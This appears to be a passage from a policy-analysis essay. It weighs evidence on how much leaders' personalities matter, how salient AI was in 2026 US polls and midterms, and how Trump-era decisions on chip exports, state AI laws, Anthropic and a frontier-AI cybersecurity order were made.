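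It is hard to measure how much a leader's personality matters, because leaders with firm beliefs or a strong wish for control are probably more likely to take over technical decisions in the first place. A study of the cases in which leaders took over would therefore exaggerate how much personality would matter if circumstances forced an ordinary leader to decide.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by looking at decisions that a leader could hardly escape. When the Atomic Energy Commission split over the hydrogen bomb, for example, somebody above it had to choose. Decisions that only the leader can legally make are also more useful here than ones the leader chose to take over from subordinates. Even then, some leaders will study the question for months while others sign whatever their staff recommend.

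The circularity also means that an uninvolved leader may still have influenced the outcome. If one president leaves a decision to an agency and another would have taken it over, personality can affect the result even though the president knows nothing about the details.

### How a leader's experience affects the advisers

Elizabeth Saunders argues in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that experienced advisers cannot fully make up for a leader's inexperience. Voters often hear that an inexperienced candidate will have such advisers.

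First, leaders who know a field can monitor their advisers better. They notice gaps in a plan, and advisers who expect hard questions prepare for them. Second, inexperienced leaders give their advisers more real power, because the advisers know their conclusions will probably stand. This can make the advisers overconfident and less likely to look for information outside their own plans. Third, an inexperienced leader may find it harder to tolerate a prominent dissenter, since open disagreement would draw attention to the leader's weakness.

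The second reason is especially relevant to technical issues. Saunders draws on a model by the economist Steven Callander. In simpler models, an expert knows a single fact that the leader doesn't, and a leader who learns it can decide just as well. Callander considers policies so complex that one fact, or even a long briefing, will not make the leader an expert, so the adviser has real authority. Saunders argues that a leader's inexperience has a similar effect.

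To test her argument, she compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president. His son had almost no foreign policy experience. Several senior officials served both men. Dick Cheney was secretary of defense in the first war and vice president in the second, and Colin Powell was the top military officer in the first and secretary of state in the second.

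In October 1990 the elder Bush asked for a briefing on how to attack the Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait. Cheney and Powell first went through the plan, asked many questions and judged parts of it unwise. Cheney believed that Bush needed to understand the risks step by step. Bush also had many questions and concluded, as Cheney had, that the military was not ready to attack.

In March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, the younger Bush asked about plans for governing Iraq after the war. General Tommy Franks replied that each major city and town would have a "lord mayor", and there was little further discussion. On another occasion Bush asked his national security adviser whether "a humanitarian army" would follow the troops into Iraq. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, wanted a small force and controlled the postwar planning. Nobody properly tested the optimistic assumptions in that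 planning.

Powell thought Cheney had not changed much between the wars, but that the elder Bush and his team had kept him in check. The elder Bush blamed his son rather than Cheney for how much power Cheney had. Both men had reasons to see it that way, since Powell had lost many of the arguments and the elder Bush was defending people he had appointed.

Saunders acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made inaction seem more dangerous, and the 2003 war was partly a consequence of leaving Saddam Hussein in power in 1991. Officials may also have avoided detailed postwar planning because it would have made it harder to win support for the war. She thinks these explanations are incomplete, partly because postwar failure was an obvious political risk for the president.

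Comparing George W. Bush's earlier and later decisions on Iraq helps a little. By 2007, when he decided to send more troops, he was asking more questions, consulting outside experts and overruling powerful opponents of the plan. His greater experience may explain the change, but so may four years of evidence that the original approach was failing.

George W. Bush's close questioning of advisers about stem cells is harder to explain by experience, since he had no scientific training and had been president for only a few months. Interest in a subject can apparently make up for some lack of experience. He may also have questioned them more closely because stem cells raised a moral question he felt able to judge, whereas planning the occupation of Iraq required knowledge he didn't have.

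### What happens when leaders die

All these studies of presidents rely on a few cases and a good deal of interpretation. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested the effect of leaders on a larger scale. Comparing economic growth under successive leaders would normally be misleading, because a bad economy can drive a leader from office. They therefore examined leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy.

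They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, 77 died of natural causes or in accidents. Usable growth data existed for 57 of these deaths. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

Growth varies from year to year, so they needed to know whether it changed by more than usual when a leader died. They squared the change in growth around each death, divided the square by the value expected from that country's ordinary fluctuations, and averaged the results. This average, *J*, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference.

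| | Deaths | *J* | Chance of such a large result if leaders made no difference (two tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leaders | 57 | 1.31 | 6% and 2% |
| Autocracies | 29 | 1.62 | 2% and 4% |
| Democracies | 22 | 1.00 | 46% and 11% |

Six of the deaths fall into neither category. Jones and Olken repeated the exercise for all leaders with the dates moved back five or six years and found no unusual changes in growth, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

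*J* also gives an estimate of how much leaders differ. If *σ* is the usual variation in annual growth and *T* is the number of years in each period, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is

*σ*√((*J* − 1)/*T*)

With *σ* at 6 percentage points, *T* at 5 years and *J* at 1.31, this comes to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For autocrats alone it is about 2.1 points. The formula assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. If successors usually resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger.

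After the deaths, growth rose in some countries and fell in others, with no change on average, as one would expect if some replacements were better leaders and others worse. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. The effect on growth was strongest for autocrats who ruled without political parties, although only nine of the deaths were in that group.

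A change in growth after a death suggests that both of Greenstein's requirements were met. The leader's actions must have affected the economy, and the successor must have acted differently. If growth doesn't change, we cannot tell which requirement failed. A democratic leader may have little control over the economy, or the successor may come from the same party and continue the same policies. With only 22 deaths, the tests may also miss a small effect.

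Who is president or prime minister could still matter despite the result for democracies. Growth depends on thousands of decisions by companies, legislatures and central banks, so a leader could settle an important technical question without visibly affecting growth. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in war and civil conflict and found none, but they caution that such conflicts may be too rare for their data to reveal an effect.

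In the study, an autocrat without a party or legislature to contend with appears to have a large effect on the economy, while institutions restrain most democratic leaders. If so, a democratic leader's personality should matter most when the leader can act without those restraints, as in a secret military program or a crisis.

### The skeptics and the replies

Byman and Pollack describe two common reasons why many political scientists leave individual leaders out of their explanations. Domestic politics, institutions and pressure from other countries may outweigh anything one person wants. And even if individuals sometimes matter, they may differ too much to support any general theory. Byman and Pollack think political scientists underestimate what they can learn about leaders. Studies like Hermann's at least show that researchers can compare leaders on the same measures.

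Robert Jervis raised harder objections in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013), one of which concerns selection. Politicians go through similar careers and contests on their way to the top, which may remove anyone very unusual, so the plausible contenders for leader could be much alike. Selection can also make leaders seem more important than they are. If voters who want a tougher foreign policy elect a tough president, the president's character will match the policy even if the voters' mood caused both the election result and the policy.

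One reply is that close elections could have produced a different leader. Dyson asks how Richard Nixon would have handled the Cuban missile crisis if a few more votes had gone his way in 1960. The 2000 election took 36 days and a Supreme Court ruling to settle, so it is hard to argue that the country's mood required Bush rather than Gore. But close US elections are usually between candidates of different parties, so they show more about the effect of changing the party in power than about the effect of a leader's personality.

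Deaths in office avoid part of the selection problem, because no voter or rival chooses when they happen. But somebody still chooses the successor, who may therefore resemble the previous leader. An American vice president, for example, owes the post largely to the president he or she would replace. A change of leader could then look unimportant even if a randomly chosen successor would have acted quite differently.

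Jervis's other objection is that nobody can rerun history with a different leader. We can compare leaders with their rivals, but rivals don't have to make the decision and may speak differently as a result. Greenstein notes that George W. Bush, for example, campaigned in 2000 against an expansive foreign policy, and that nothing in his campaign suggested he would go to war in Afghanistan and Iraq. If Bush had lost, historians might have cited his speeches as proof that he would never have invaded Iraq.

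Some scholars reply that the skeptics separate leaders from their circumstances too sharply. Kaarbo quotes Hermann and Joe Hagan's argument that leaders themselves define the constraints on their governments, because they plan according to how they perceive those constraints. If one leader thinks Congress will block a plan and another thinks it can be persuaded, they face different constraints in practice. This is a fair point, but it has limits, because a leader who wrongly expects Congress to agree will still lose the vote.

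Another reply is that leaders may matter even if their usual effect is small. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* reports that researchers studying companies and laboratory groups have sometimes put the effect of leadership at 10% or 15%. A small difference can lead to very different results later, because each decision changes the options for the next. This is plausible for a decision to start a war or a weapons program, but it also makes the leader's share of the outcome harder to measure.

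The best answer to Jervis's second objection is to measure leaders before they face the decision. Otherwise a researcher could too easily call a president aggressive because he started a war, and then explain the war by his aggression. Saunders chose experience partly for this reason, since anyone can check what jobs a president has held. A prediction based on such evidence can prove wrong, which makes it more informative than a personality sketch written after the decision.

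## How salient is frontier AI, and with whom?

According to the common view, a leader will step into frontier AI policy if enough people care about it. Polls from 2026 differ widely on how many do, from almost nobody to a majority of voters.

### Why the polls disagree

Pollsters measure salience in two main ways. One is the most-important-problem question that Lavertu used, which people answer in their own words. The other is prompted importance, where people rate issues from a list. Very few people name AI in response to the first, but it rates fairly high on the second.

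In May, Gallup (2026) asked 1,001 adults to name the most important problem facing the country. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology", its closest category to AI, and the figure had not gone above 1% in any month since November 2025. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

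In October, pollsters asked about AI directly. A poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) found that 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In a Gallup survey, 30% of registered voters called the construction of data centers, which house the servers AI runs on, extremely important to their vote.

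| Poll (2026) | Question | AI or data centers | Another issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | Country's most important problem, in own words | Under 0.5% | 37%, all economic problems |
| Pew, July | One issue candidates should talk about, in own words | Under 4% | 29%, all economic issues |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues for your vote | 35% | 85%, the economy |
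| Gallup, October | Extremely important to your vote | 30% (data centers) | 47%, Iran |

Much of the gap comes from how many answers people give. Gallup accepted more than one answer in May, but people gave only about 1.3 on average, so an issue that came fourth on everyone's list would hardly show up. The AP-NORC figures for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so the average adult counted more than three of those five among the most important issues. For many of the 35% who included AI, it probably ranked behind several other issues.

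Offering respondents a list of issues raises the figures for every issue, but proportionally most for minor ones. On Pew's open question, 29% named the economy. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called it very important in October, roughly three times as many. For AI, the figure was under 4% on Pew's open question and 35% on AP-NORC's question, at least about nine times as high, although the questions and samples were different. People who would not name AI themselves can easily agree that it matters once a pollster mentions it.

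Ratings also depend on how strongly people feel about politics in general. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues in Gallup's October survey as more important than Republicans did. Surveys that use a fixed list also can't measure the salience of issues left off it. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) offered likely voters eight issues in February, including education and climate change but not AI.

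The open question may miss some concern about AI because of how Gallup sorts the answers. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might say "jobs", and someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills might say "the cost of living". Only 1% named unemployment or jobs in May, so that category can include few people worried about AI. The 15% who named the cost of living could include more, but most of them probably had groceries and rent in mind.

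### What the midterm elections showed

Newer evidence, from the congressional and state elections of November 2026, also seems contradictory. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, who said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), more than half of exit poll respondents counted data centers among their top issues.

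Data centers can hardly have been most voters' first concern. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy. If each voter could choose only one, that leaves about 3 in 10 for everything else. The exit poll and Cygnal's results are compatible if the exit pollsters let voters call several issues important, while Cygnal looked for the main reason behind each vote. The two also asked about different things, and a person who objects to a data center being built nearby may not think of it as an AI issue.

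Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to Mills. Such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where a developer wants to build and opponents have organized, so the results are better evidence of how strongly people feel in those places than of opinion in the rest of the country.

Candidates for higher office also campaigned on the issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. That doesn't prove the issue won them any of those races. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes an ad by a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania that likened the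 industry to earlier big companies that "left us with their mess to clean up". Garekar links the anger there to utility bills and fears about jobs. Data centers seem to matter to voters largely because they affect the cost of living, which was already one of their main concerns.

### Concern without priority

Many people worry about AI, or want the government to control it, without treating it as a priority. In a September Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, also reported by EconoTimes, 91% considered AI guardrails important. That is easy to agree with, because the word "guardrails" doesn't imply a trade-off. The poll also found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, which is a better test of support.

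Opposition to data centers is also broad. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that 7 in 10 Americans opposed having one built locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed in September, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of November voters were opposed. People were somewhat less negative about data centers in general. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in late October, 52% said building new ones was bad for the country and 26% said it was good.

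The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

But voters wanted the next Congress to work on other things first. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be one of Congress's highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war with Iran. Cygnal found the same split between concern and priority. AI drove hardly any votes, but when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

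In ordinary times, a president who ignores an issue like this will lose few votes. But opinion is already so lopsided that salience could rise quickly after an accident, leaving the president little time to persuade people that the existing policy was sensible. At a *Newsweek* webinar that Mills reported on, a communications adviser to several Democratic campaigns said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt the world was slipping out of their control. If he is right, a visible gesture by the president might satisfy many of them, whatever its effect on the technology.

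Low salience on the open question also affects how much freedom a president has. Lavertu found that Congress gave the executive branch less discretion on issues that people had named often over the long run. People have rarely named technology, so his finding implies that Congress has left the executive branch a lot of discretion on AI.

### Do politicians and other elites care more?

Leaders hear about public opinion partly through other politicians and their staff. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, senior congressional staffers picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% chose AI or data centers, with little difference between the parties, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. These are guesses about voters rather than staffers' own views of AI's importance, but they suggest that before the election, few people in Congress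 expected voters to punish them over AI.

Parliamentary speeches are a more direct sign of what politicians find worth discussing. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the American, British, German, Indian and Japanese ones, from January 2023 through April 2026. They searched the speeches for terms related to AI, automation and algorithms in the various languages. The share containing such a term rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, so these figures probably include some that had little to do with AI.

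Chueri and Törnberg were mainly interested in AI's effects on work. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the relevant speeches. When they checked it against 538 speeches that a researcher had classified by hand, its relevance classifications matched 97.8% of the time. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying this by AI's share of all speeches shows that speeches about AI and work grew quickly but remained rare, going from about 0.2% of all speeches to about 0.6%.

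Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity for workers and the economy, and to favor investment and wider use. This held after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, country and year. A head of government will therefore tend to hear more enthusiasm for AI from governing parties than from the opposition. The study doesn't separate frontier models from other kinds of AI, so it can't show how much politicians care about frontier AI.

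Some smaller groups have much more at stake. Investors have put large sums into data centers, which earn nothing if local governments refuse permission to build them. CBS News published a video with its exit-poll results about a plunge in the stock market as Americans rebuked data center development. Share prices fall for many reasons, but a president can see such a fall the same day, while the next election may be two years away.

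Campaign donations reflect how much a few people care, and those people may care about something narrow, such as a single export rule. Miller's study of White House visitor logs suggests that donations increase access only modestly. Press coverage is also an uncertain guide to salience, since Rutledge found that presidents led the news agenda more often than they followed it. A burst of stories about AI may show only that the president has just talked about it.

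Opinion polls do not identify security officials as a separate group, and much of what these officials tell a president is secret. They can still help bring an issue to the president without any public pressure, as happened with the hydrogen bomb.

### Which audience does a leader respond to?

A leader has most reason to respond to whichever group can do the most damage, or offer the most help, on an issue. For frontier AI, that group depends on the part of the policy. Voters can punish politicians over data centers. They are less likely to notice a change in chip export rules, but a foreign government will.

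This makes the common view harder to test. Almost any issue is salient to somebody, so after a president has made a decision, anyone can find a group that cared about the issue and say that salience explains the president's involvement. Researchers can test the view fairly only if they say beforehand which group should matter.

The table does this for five parts of AI policy in the United States, using Gormley's four kinds of politics and the four-step scale of involvement. The placements are based partly on judgment, because most of the polls were about AI in general or about data centers.

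| Part of AI policy | Salience with voters | Other group most likely to matter | Technical complexity | Gormley's cell | Predicted level for the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center siting | High | Investors, builders | Fairly low | Hearing room | Uninvolved in particular sites, chooses among options on national policy |
| Children's use of chatbots | Probably high, at least with parents | AI companies | Fairly low | Hearing room | Approves |
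| Chip exports | Low | Foreign governments, security officials, chip companies | High | Board room for voters, operating room for these groups | Chooses among options |
| Release of new models | Low until something goes wrong | AI companies, security officials | High | Board room, then operating room | Uninvolved at first, then chooses among options |
| Testing standards | Low | AI companies, specialists | High | Board room | Uninvolved |

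Data center siting comes closest to the ban on smoking in bars. Forecasting what a data center will do to electricity prices takes some expertise, but anyone can understand what it means to refuse permission for one. If only salience and complexity mattered, we would expect a president to get involved. But local and state governments make most decisions about particular sites, so governors and mayors will feel the pressure first. A president also faces voters who want fewer data centers and investors who want more, and Weaver's work on blame suggests that politicians in this position prefer to let someone else decide. The president will most likely pick a national measure that can please both sides, such as a rule on who pays for the extra electricity, and stay away from individual sites.

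Children's use of chatbots should be an easier subject for a leader. Age limits and parental controls are simple to explain, although checking a user's age reliably is hard to do. Few people will argue openly that chatbots should be less safe for children, so a leader can gain credit with little risk of blame. But if the president's advisers largely agree, they will have little reason to present competing options. Hennessey's account of how decisions reach a president implies that, in that case, the president will approve a single recommendation and then announce it, perhaps at a large ceremony.

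Chip export policy covers the sale of advanced AI chips to other countries, above all China. An official writing the rules has to judge which chips matter for AI and how soon other countries could make their own. Most voters will not follow these questions, so the case for expecting a president to take part depends on the other groups and on two findings from earlier research. The issue crosses departments, since it affects trade, defense and diplomacy, and Hermann and colleagues found that powerful leaders tend to take over foreign policy problems that involve high-level diplomacy. A president can also state the main question, whether to sell the country's best chips to a rival, in a sentence and leave specialists to write the performance limits.

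The release of new models is normally a matter for the companies that make them and the officials who deal with them. The companies know far more than anyone else about what a model can do, so Culpepper's argument about quiet politics applies, and they will probably get most of what they want while voters aren't watching. A serious accident or attack would quickly change that. Deciding whether to allow a particular model would be no easier, but the president would have a strong reason to be seen making the decision. Model release is the most likely of the five to change cells.

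Testing standards set out how to check a model for dangerous abilities and what result counts as a pass. The 86% support for independent standards shows only that people like the idea, which isn't enough to put the standards in the operating room with the pandemic vaccine. Very few people could say which tests a model should have to pass, or would notice if the government changed one. The president may have to decide whether testing is compulsory, which is a short question about values and power. The tests themselves should stay with an agency, or with outside specialists and the companies.

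Some outcomes would clearly count against these predictions. If a president left chip exports to the Commerce Department while security officials and foreign governments were pressing hard, salience among elites would seem to matter less than the table implies. If a president started rewriting testing standards without an accident or much voter attention, neither salience nor complexity could explain it, and the more likely reason would be the president's personal interest in the subject.

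## Who made the main American decisions on frontier AI?

Trump initiated few of the main American decisions on frontier AI himself. More often he approved or rejected proposals that aides, cabinet secretaries or company executives had already shaped, or settled disputes over them. Biden seems to have worked much the same way. The evidence is mostly news reporting, and much of it comes from anonymous officials who took a side in the disputes they describe.

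Trump's advisers disagree about how closely the government should oversee AI companies. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favor some oversight. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises him, worries that regulation would slow the companies down. So does Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A Politico report summarized in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes a third camp under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted tighter restrictions on the most powerful models in case foreign adversaries turned them into weapons. Michael works for Hegseth, so even officials in the same department are in different camps.

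Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has no government post, but The New Indian Express's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) lists him and Sacks as advisers to Trump on AI.

### Biden's order and its repeal

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed the most detailed American order on AI yet. It required companies to report on the training of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and to share the results of their safety tests. For this it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The order also gave tasks to dozens of agencies and assigned much of the technical work to the Commerce Department.

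Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the executive order. The Associated Press reported at the time that Biden had discussed AI with his cabinet, his science advisers and technology executives, and had told his staff to move quickly. Reed said that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI while at Camp David, and that it had given him more to worry about. So Biden probably wanted an order of some kind. But his aides had an obvious reason to present an 80-year-old president as curious and energetic, and there is no public record of the options they gave him. He probably approved a text his staff had written, and is unlikely to have chosen the number of calculations it set as a threshold.

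Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other actions. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order the previous summer. On January 23 he signed a short replacement, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and gave Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan. The replacement set the general direction and left nearly all the content to advisers. Trump's role again looks like approval, in this case of something he had campaigned on.

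### Selling chips to China

Trump was much more active on chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, making it just weak enough to comply with Biden-era export limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for it, which stopped sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction and met Trump in July. Within days, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licenses.

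On August 11 Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales in return for his approval, and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. AMD, a rival chipmaker, got the same deal. Trump enjoys telling stories about his own negotiating, so this one should be treated with some caution. Nvidia confirmed in its financial filing that month that officials expected at least 15%, and that the government had published no regulation requiring it. The filing supports Trump's account of the terms, but not of who thought of them. Still, the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the idea is unlikely to have come from the officials who normally handle licenses.

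In the fall Trump considered letting Nvidia sell China more powerful chips. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had wanted to discuss Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips with Xi Jinping in October, but that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer advised against it. On December 8 he announced on Truth Social that he had told Xi that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip much more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind Blackwell. The US government would take 25% of the sales. The Commerce Department worked out the licensing conditions and published them in January 2026.

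Trump had real alternatives in this case, and people he trusted urged opposite courses. He followed his cabinet on Blackwell and gave Huang much of what he wanted on the H200. On the four-step scale, he chose among options, and if his account of the 20% is accurate, he also initiated the revenue share.

### The order against state AI laws

In 2025 Congress twice declined to stop states from regulating AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December lawmakers left a similar provision out of the annual defense bill. On December 11 Trump signed an order that sought to limit state regulation without Congress. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal money for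 broadband.

Sacks was the order's most prominent advocate inside the administration, and a draft that leaked in November gave him a say in how agencies would carry it out. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard while the draft was circulating. The final order called for draft federal legislation that would leave state child safety rules alone, perhaps because several Republican governors had objected to the whole idea. Trump clearly agreed with the aim, but there is no sign that he compared competing drafts, so "approved" best describes his role.

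### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The next big decision began as a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, as a Pentagon deadline approached, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then said he would make Anthropic the first American business to be designated a supply-chain risk, which would bar defense contractors from using its models on Pentagon work.

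Hegseth had the legal authority to make the designation, and his department had run the negotiations. Trump's announcement also covered agencies that had no dispute with the company. He must at least have approved this wider ban, but public statements from the same afternoon can't show whether it was his idea or whether Hegseth asked him for support.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

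### The order that Trump shelved and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company gave access only to selected companies, but officials worried about the harm such models could do to banks and other essential services. They drafted an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most powerful models up to 90 days before giving other trusted partners access.

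Trump was due to sign the executive order in front of AI executives on Thursday, May 21, but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had all spoken with him since the previous evening. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) adds that Sacks, who no longer held his White House post, phoned him that day. Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the order. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes him as saying it "could have been a blocker".

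Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* gives the staff a larger part, reporting that the lobbying worked because the executives could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. These officials may well have helped, but the phone calls and Trump's explanation suggest that he made the final decision. If the staff had settled the matter among themselves, they would probably have done so before inviting the executives.

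Less than two weeks later, on June 2, Trump signed a revised version. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with reviving the order over Sacks's initial resistance. Two officials told WIRED that senior aides had persuaded Trump that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely.

The signed order was close to the shelved version. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. Both versions were voluntary, and both said that nothing in them authorized mandatory licensing. Trump may have asked for the shorter period, or his aides may have guessed what he would accept.

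This is the best-documented case of Trump changing the course of a decision on AI safety. He received a single recommendation both times, which puts his role at the "approves" level, but his refusal shows that his approval was more than a formality. The order left almost all the technical work to others. It directed Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model would be covered. The NSA would then decide which models met it.

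The order also put Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. An industry source asked Axios what expertise Treasury had in this. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says that most of the government's cyber specialists work elsewhere, and suggests that Treasury's role reflects both concern for banks and Bessent's activity on the issue. It also notes that the order gave Wiles a specific part in designating the covered models. Under Rudalevige's theory of contingent centralization, technical work would go to the agency with the best information, but here Bessent's energy and standing seem to have mattered at least as much.

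### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. On June 9 the company had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to make it fit for public use. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it.

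Accounts differ on how this came about. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy raised the problem during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials sent him to Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback. The accounts therefore differ on who put the issue on the agenda, but in neither was it Trump.

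By the next morning Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and others were discussing what to do. Officials took Amazon's findings to the NSA and concluded that they had "proof". About half a dozen senior officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to try to persuade him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Cai and Haslett report that Lutnick was one of these officials and that several White House aides joined some of the calls. Amodei replied that this bypass was narrow and less dangerous than one that would remove all the safeguards.

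Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick told Amodei that the shutdown was the goal.

Officials had considered export controls before Jassy's warning. A news report reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Lawmakers demand answers* says they did so when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but held off once Anthropic revoked that access. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable came out. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti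 (2026) reports being told that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The jailbreak may therefore have provided an opportunity to impose controls that security officials already wanted.

Trump's own role is less clear. Axios reports that Lutnick called Amodei "at the direction of President Trump". The Star's *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* (2026) likewise says that Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, though news reports often use a president's name to mean the whole administration. Cai and Haslett's detailed list of the people at the meeting and on the calls doesn't include him. A week later Trump told Axios (2026) that he had "maybe" regarded Anthropic as a threat to national security, and that a competitor and part owner had "turned Anthropic in", so he knew the outline of events by then. He most likely approved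 a plan that Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and Lutnick had worked out, and he may have chosen between that plan and a milder one.

The official account does not mention Jassy. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own risk assessment. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's small office for testing AI models. But Kessler had joined some of the calls, and he had a reason to make the decision sound like routine expert work, since lawyers were already questioning its legal basis. The government may have done its own tests on June 12, but they can hardly have been thorough if a letter went out the day after Jassy's warning.

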